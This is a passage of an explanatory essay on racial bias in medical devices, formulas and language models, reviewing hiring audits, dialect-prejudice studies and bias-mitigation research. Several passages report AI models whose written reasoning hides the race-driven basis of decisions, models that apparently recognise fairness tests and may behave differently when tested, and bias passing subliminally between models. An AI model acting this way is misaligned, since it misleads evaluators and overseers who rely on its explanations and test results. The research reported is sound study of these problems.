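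Researchers know less about how much harm results. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review of earlier studies, found the evidence insufficient for firm conclusions but suggested that Black patients with undetected low oxygen may get worse treatment. The error also affects other diagnoses. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that sleep studies relying on oxygen readings detected about 20% fewer breathing interruptions in Black participants than in white ones.

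The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears the devices for sale, recommended in 2013 that manufacturers test them on people with a range of skin colours, but did not require it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University searched the FDA's clearance summaries for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Sleep Review reports that 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained at least one of these terms, up from 4.1% before the recommendation.

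In January 2025 the FDA published a draft of new advice on testing and labelling, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, which would not bind manufacturers either. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the agency's list of plans for that year, included oximeters in neither of its priority lists. In October 2026 the agency made finishing the advice a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027 (Taylor 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*), which means it will publish a final version if resources permit. The advice was still a draft in early December 2026.

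An untested assumption may explain the bias in the first oximeters but, as with Kodak's film, it doesn't explain well why the bias continued in models designed after researchers reported the problem.

### Is a formula easier to fix than a person?

Mullainathan, who worked on both the health-care study and the proof about risk scores, argued in a 2019 New York Times essay that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. His earlier experiment with matched résumés had shown that employers favoured white-sounding names, but it offered no way to change the employers' behaviour. In the health-care study, his team traced the bias to the outcome the algorithm was built to predict, and found a better one. Hiring discrimination against Black Americans, by contrast, had not clearly narrowed in the 25 years of experiments that Quillian's team reviewed.

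The kidney formula supports him too. A hospital could run a patient's 2015 blood test through a different formula and work out when the patient should have joined the transplant list, but nobody could redo a doctor's intuitive judgment from that year with the prejudice removed.

A formula may also decide better than a person. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues trained a program on New York City bail cases. They estimated that it could have cut missed court dates by about a quarter without jailing more people, while also reducing racial disparities. Missed court dates are a better test than arrests because they do not depend on where the police patrol. But this was a simulation, and real judges can overrule a score. In Kentucky, where the score came with a recommended decision, the economist Alex Albright found that judges overrode the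 recommendation for moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendants were Black.

Bias is also easier to fix when researchers have access to a formula's data and workings. Obermeyer's team had both the scores and the patients' medical records, and the manufacturer cooperated. Northpointe treated the workings of COMPAS as a trade secret, and in *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using it as long as they were warned about its limits.

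Being able to examine a formula or device does not ensure that its bias gets corrected. Anyone with a blood-gas machine could have checked an oximeter in the 1980s, and some researchers did. The race multiplier in the kidney formula was in print for 22 years before a task force replaced it. According to Paul Williams, students and activists started the debate. They had to persuade two medical organisations to change one formula, whereas ending the same bias in individual doctors would have meant persuading each of them. But laboratories across the country had been using the formula, so it could harm far more patients than one prejudiced doctor could.

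## Do language models pass on bias from the text they learn from?

The race multiplier in the kidney formula was one number in a published equation, so doctors could find it and remove it. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, contains billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Developers set them by having the program guess the next word in a vast amount of text and adjusting the numbers to improve its guesses. If the text mentions one race alongside crime more often than another, the improved guesses will reflect that pattern. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that much simpler programs, which learned only which words tend to occur together, already showed associations like those psychologists measure in people.

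### Who is the designer?

A model's leanings can also come from later stages of its development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its Claude models describes how the company collected and filtered public internet text, other datasets and text generated by other models, then trained the models towards the values in a written constitution. Paid workers also help improve its models by choosing between answers. An employer who uses such a model adds their own instructions, such as a job description or an order to pick only the best tenth of applicants.

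The designers of a hiring tool built on a language model are the developers, who chose the text and the training methods, and to a lesser extent the employer, who wrote the instructions. Most of the people who wrote the text, such as someone who mocked Black speech on a web forum fifteen years ago, had no part in designing the tool.

Language models don't fit well with the claim that technologies carry forward their designers' bias. The delegates who wrote Mississippi's list of crimes put their own hostility into it, whereas a model's developers may be trying to keep out prejudice in text that other people wrote. The closest earlier case is the health-care program that chose patients by predicted cost, because its developers relied on records that unequal access to care had already distorted. But developers can also add a leaning that the text did not have, through the ratings they pay people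 to give the model's answers and the principles they write for it to follow.

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that developers study how their choices affect fairness, and that companies using the models test them in use. It also reports that researchers know little about how early development decisions lead to unfair results later. Outsiders can change a prompt and see how the output changes, but few can afford to retrain a large model to measure the effect of one batch of training text.

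### What dialect brought out

The best-known evidence that language models absorb prejudice from text covers models from GPT-2 to the 2023 version of GPT-4, so it is now mostly of historical interest. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from the study of language in which people listen to the same speaker in two dialects and judge each version. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved people, with translations into standard English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". Without mentioning race, they measured which words each model was likely to use to describe the writer of each version.

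The adjectives GPT-4 associated most strongly with the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When researchers asked it directly about African Americans, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Four psychology studies between 1933 and 2012 had recorded Americans' stereotypes of Black people. The models' associations with the dialect were closest to the 1933 stereotypes, and more negative than those from any of the four studies.

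African American English also affected the models' judgments about work and crime. They linked its speakers with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and rarely with psychologist, professor or economist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants already found guilty of first-degree murder, they favoured death over life in prison in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

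Because the paired tweets mean the same thing, their subject matter cannot explain the gap. Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether the models judged any dialect, or any departure from standard English, more harshly, and found that this could not adequately explain the results. But the trials were artificial, and no court had asked a model to sentence anyone based on a tweet. The experiment is better evidence that the models had learned the stereotype than of how much harm it did.

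Training on human ratings did not remove the bias against African American English. GPT-3.5, which was trained this way, described African Americans much more favourably than its predecessor GPT-3 did, but its associations with the dialect were about as negative. Hofmann and colleagues say this training teaches models to hide their racism. The results could also mean that developers and raters mostly catch open racism. Developers filter out openly racist text, and raters can see that an insult to a named race is wrong. But parodies of Black speech can get past those filters, and raters who never see a dialect test can't correct the bias it would reveal.

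### Is this color-blind racism?

Hofmann and colleagues cite *Racism without Racists* and argue that the models reproduce the subtler racism that Bonilla-Silva thinks replaced the open kind. The comparison fits, because the white students he studied also seemed less prejudiced on a questionnaire than in conversation.

But Bonilla-Silva's theory is about why people keep a racial order going, and none of the reasons he gives apply to a language model. In his account, white people benefit from the order, but a model gains nothing if a speaker of standard English gets the job. His interviewees also justified themselves by appealing to equal opportunity or culture, while the models in this experiment only supplied the most likely word.

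His later emphasis on habit fits somewhat better, since he thinks people absorb white ways of life as normal without deciding to. But a person with such habits lives among others who share and reward them, while a finished model's associations stay the same unless someone changes them. Any interests belong to the people around the model. A developer loses customers if its chatbot insults a race, but is unlikely to lose any over bias found by a dialect test that few people have heard of. This may partly explain why the open stereotypes improved first.

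### Models that pass the usual tests

In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024, final version 2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues found a similar split without using dialect. They first gave GPT-4 three standard tests of bias, and it did well. One test describes two people and asks which of them did something, without giving enough information to tell. GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of these questions by saying there was no way to know.

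They then adapted a test that psychologists use on people. The model receives a list of pleasant and unpleasant words in random order and has to write "black" or "white" after each. The score combines two shares:

bias = (unpleasant share of the words marked "black") + (pleasant share of the words marked "white") − 1

Marking words at random gives a score of about ½ + ½ − 1 = 0. In one typical answer, GPT-4 marked all eight unpleasant words "black" and all eight pleasant ones "white", which gives the highest possible score, 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Across eight models, the researchers found stereotyped associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested, which covered gender, religion and health as well as race.

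Some of the racial score may reflect the colour words rather than bias about people, since English speakers use "black" for bad moods and "dark" for bad times. When Bai and colleagues replaced the colours with African and Arab names, the bias shrank but did not disappear. They found none with Asian and Hispanic names.

Their other test measured decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then picked one to apply for an executive job and the other for a secretary's job. It picked the Black candidate for the secretary's job more often than the white candidate. The gaps in decisions were smaller than those in word associations. The test also forces a choice that employers seldom face, because one candidate has to get the worse job. It can reveal a slight bias that would not change the outcome if each candidate applied for one job.

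Research still finds these associations in newer models. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested seven models on a Dutch street language and found that all seven linked it with names suggesting a migrant background. The link was strongest in larger and newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. It could partly reflect accurate knowledge of who speaks Straattaal, which is harmless unless a model also rates those speakers less favorably. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026), which also adapts a psychological test, found structured associations in some models but not in others.

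### Why hiring audits disagree

A language model's racial associations matter most if they change who gets a job. Researchers can test for this the way economists test employers, by submitting matched résumés that differ only in the applicant's apparent race. If the model's answers differ, that is direct discrimination, whichever race benefits.

Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) studied models that turn résumés and job advertisements into lists of numbers and rank the résumés by how closely they match the advertisements. The models favoured white-associated names in 85% of the comparisons. Because these models don't write about race, the training that makes chatbots speak well of every group may not have affected them.

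Chatbot models give a different picture. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied the design that Kline, Rose and Walters had used on large American employers. They gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a typically Black or typically white name, and asked whether to call the person for an interview. For GPT-3.5, from 2023, the name made no difference in about 94% of pairs. The rest leaned one way:

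only the white-named applicant called: 953

only the Black-named applicant called: 443

gap: (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

The gap among real employers was also 2.1 points, or 1.6 after adjusting for employer and occupation. Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. OpenAI's models favoured white names in 2023 and Black names in 2024, and showed almost no gap by 2026.

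Gao and colleagues suggest that the earliest model repeated the prejudice in the text it learned from, that later training overcorrected, and that developers have since got better at correcting it. This is plausible, but they had only one model from 2023, and they compared finished models without varying the training.

Small changes in the prompt can also create a gap. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with bare prompts that told models not to discriminate, and found almost no racial gap. They then added the sort of detail a real employer might include:

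- With a description of Meta taken from its careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points.
- When the models had to reason step by step before answering, the gap vanished.
- When the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates, it came back.

The largest gap by race or gender was 12 points when averaged over four versions of the instruction not to discriminate, and it reached 15 points for some combinations of model, setting and instruction. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers cut the phrases praising diversity from Meta's page, although those phrases had seemed an obvious explanation.

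The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. This resembles color-blind racism more closely than the dialect experiment does, because the models gave neutral reasons for decisions that race had affected. But the decisions favoured Black applicants, so the reasons did not help preserve an advantage for white applicants. An employer who reviewed only the explanations would miss bias in either direction.

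Karvonen and Marks found a way to remove most of the gap in models whose internal workings they could access. They recorded the models' internal activity on texts about Black and white people and calculated the average difference. Then, whenever a model read a résumé, they moved its activity along that difference to the midpoint between the two races. The gap fell below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1. It also shrank when the clue to race was a historically Black college rather than a name, a clue that deleting names would have left in place. One model lost nearly 4 points on a test of general knowledge, and the others lost about 1 point or less. An employer who rents a model over the internet usually cannot use this method, because the developer does not give customers access to the model's internal workings.

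An audit that only compares résumés across races could miss a penalty that applies to all of them. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless ones and found that some models marked down the named ones, whether the names were Black, Hispanic or white.

Results depend so much on the model and the prompt that an audit of one system reveals little about another. In June 2026, a federal judge ruled that Workday must face class-action claims on behalf of Black applicants and women as well as older workers, but evidence about GPT-3.5 cannot show how Workday's tools treated them.

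### What tests of 2026 models found

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent more than 40,000 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They tested decisions in hiring, lending and emergency medicine by asking the models to rate, rank, or accept or reject applicants. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant demographic gap after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The models rated Black-named applicants about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance.

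The order of the list mattered at least as much as any of this. Applicants listed first moved up by about a tenth of a place. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found much the same with four models and 210 résumés. Changing the name on a résumé showed little or no bias by race, ethnicity or Indian caste, but the order of two résumés could affect which one a model chose.

A model might also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what a set of identical applications was for, the models said it was a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. To make the purpose harder to spot, the researchers also mixed candidates of different quality. Only 2% of the models' answers then mentioned a test of bias, and there was still no clear racial gap.

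These results are evidence against the idea that current models generally mark down Black-sounding names. They don't contradict Karvonen and Marks, because Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without the company details that had brought out the gaps. Vohra and Ravikiran also signalled race only by name, so their results can't show whether the prejudice against dialect remains.

Developers mostly publish results from simpler tests. Anthropic's September 2026 report uses the same benchmark of ambiguous questions that GPT-4 had passed. One question introduces a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old and asks who was forgetful. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.1 answered "unknown" on 100% of such questions. When the text did give the answer, the model was right 89.9% of the time, and its mistakes leaned slightly away from stereotypes. These results are reassuring about open stereotyping, but GPT-4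 steered Black candidates toward the secretary's job despite its high score on the benchmark.

OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 includes a test of "first-person fairness", meaning whether a chatbot treats users differently because of who they seem to be. In an earlier study, described in *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, OpenAI used names to signal users' race and gender across 66 kinds of task. A fair result in that study would show that ChatGPT helps Lakisha with a covering letter as well as it helps Emily, but not how it would rank their applications.

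### Bias that nobody wrote down

Models can also form prejudices that were not in the text they learned from. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, describes a hiring game that researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago gave to language models after people had played it. The candidates came from four invented peoples, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, who were all equally likely to succeed at any job. After each choice, the player learned whether the hire had worked out. People who hired a Tufa as a doctor and got a bad result were unlikely to try another and discover that the first result had been bad luck. The models developed biases more readily than people did.

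The bias about the Tufa came from drawing too strong a conclusion from a few results. No writer, rater or developer had an opinion about the Tufa. In Friedman and Nissenbaum's terms, this is a kind of emergent bias. It could arise in a real company only if the employer told the model how earlier hires had turned out, but employers would naturally do that.

### Can one model pass its bias to the next?

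Anthropic also uses text generated by other models, which creates another route for bias. If an older model's answers are biased against a group, a newer model that learns from them could pick up that bias, even if the developer has since cleaned up the original web text.

Traits can pass between language models in ways that are hard to detect. In a 2025 experiment on "subliminal learning", Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists, then trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy named owls as its favourite animal far more often after this training, although the lists contained only numbers. The preference generally did not transfer when the two models started from different originals.

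Cloud and colleagues did not test racial bias, but their result suggests that a developer could not be sure of preventing a model from passing it on by deleting every sentence about race from the training text. The risk would be greatest at a company that builds several models from the same original. Desirable traits could presumably pass on in the same way, so a model that treats names evenly might make its successors fairer.

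The hiring audits show that a racial gap can disappear from one generation of models to the next, as OpenAI's later models no longer had the preference for white names that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5. But the audits cannot show whether any model learned from an earlier one's answers, because developers seldom publish which model wrote which training text. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model on the same material, adding the answers of a model with a known racial gap to one copy's training text, and giving both copies the same résumés.
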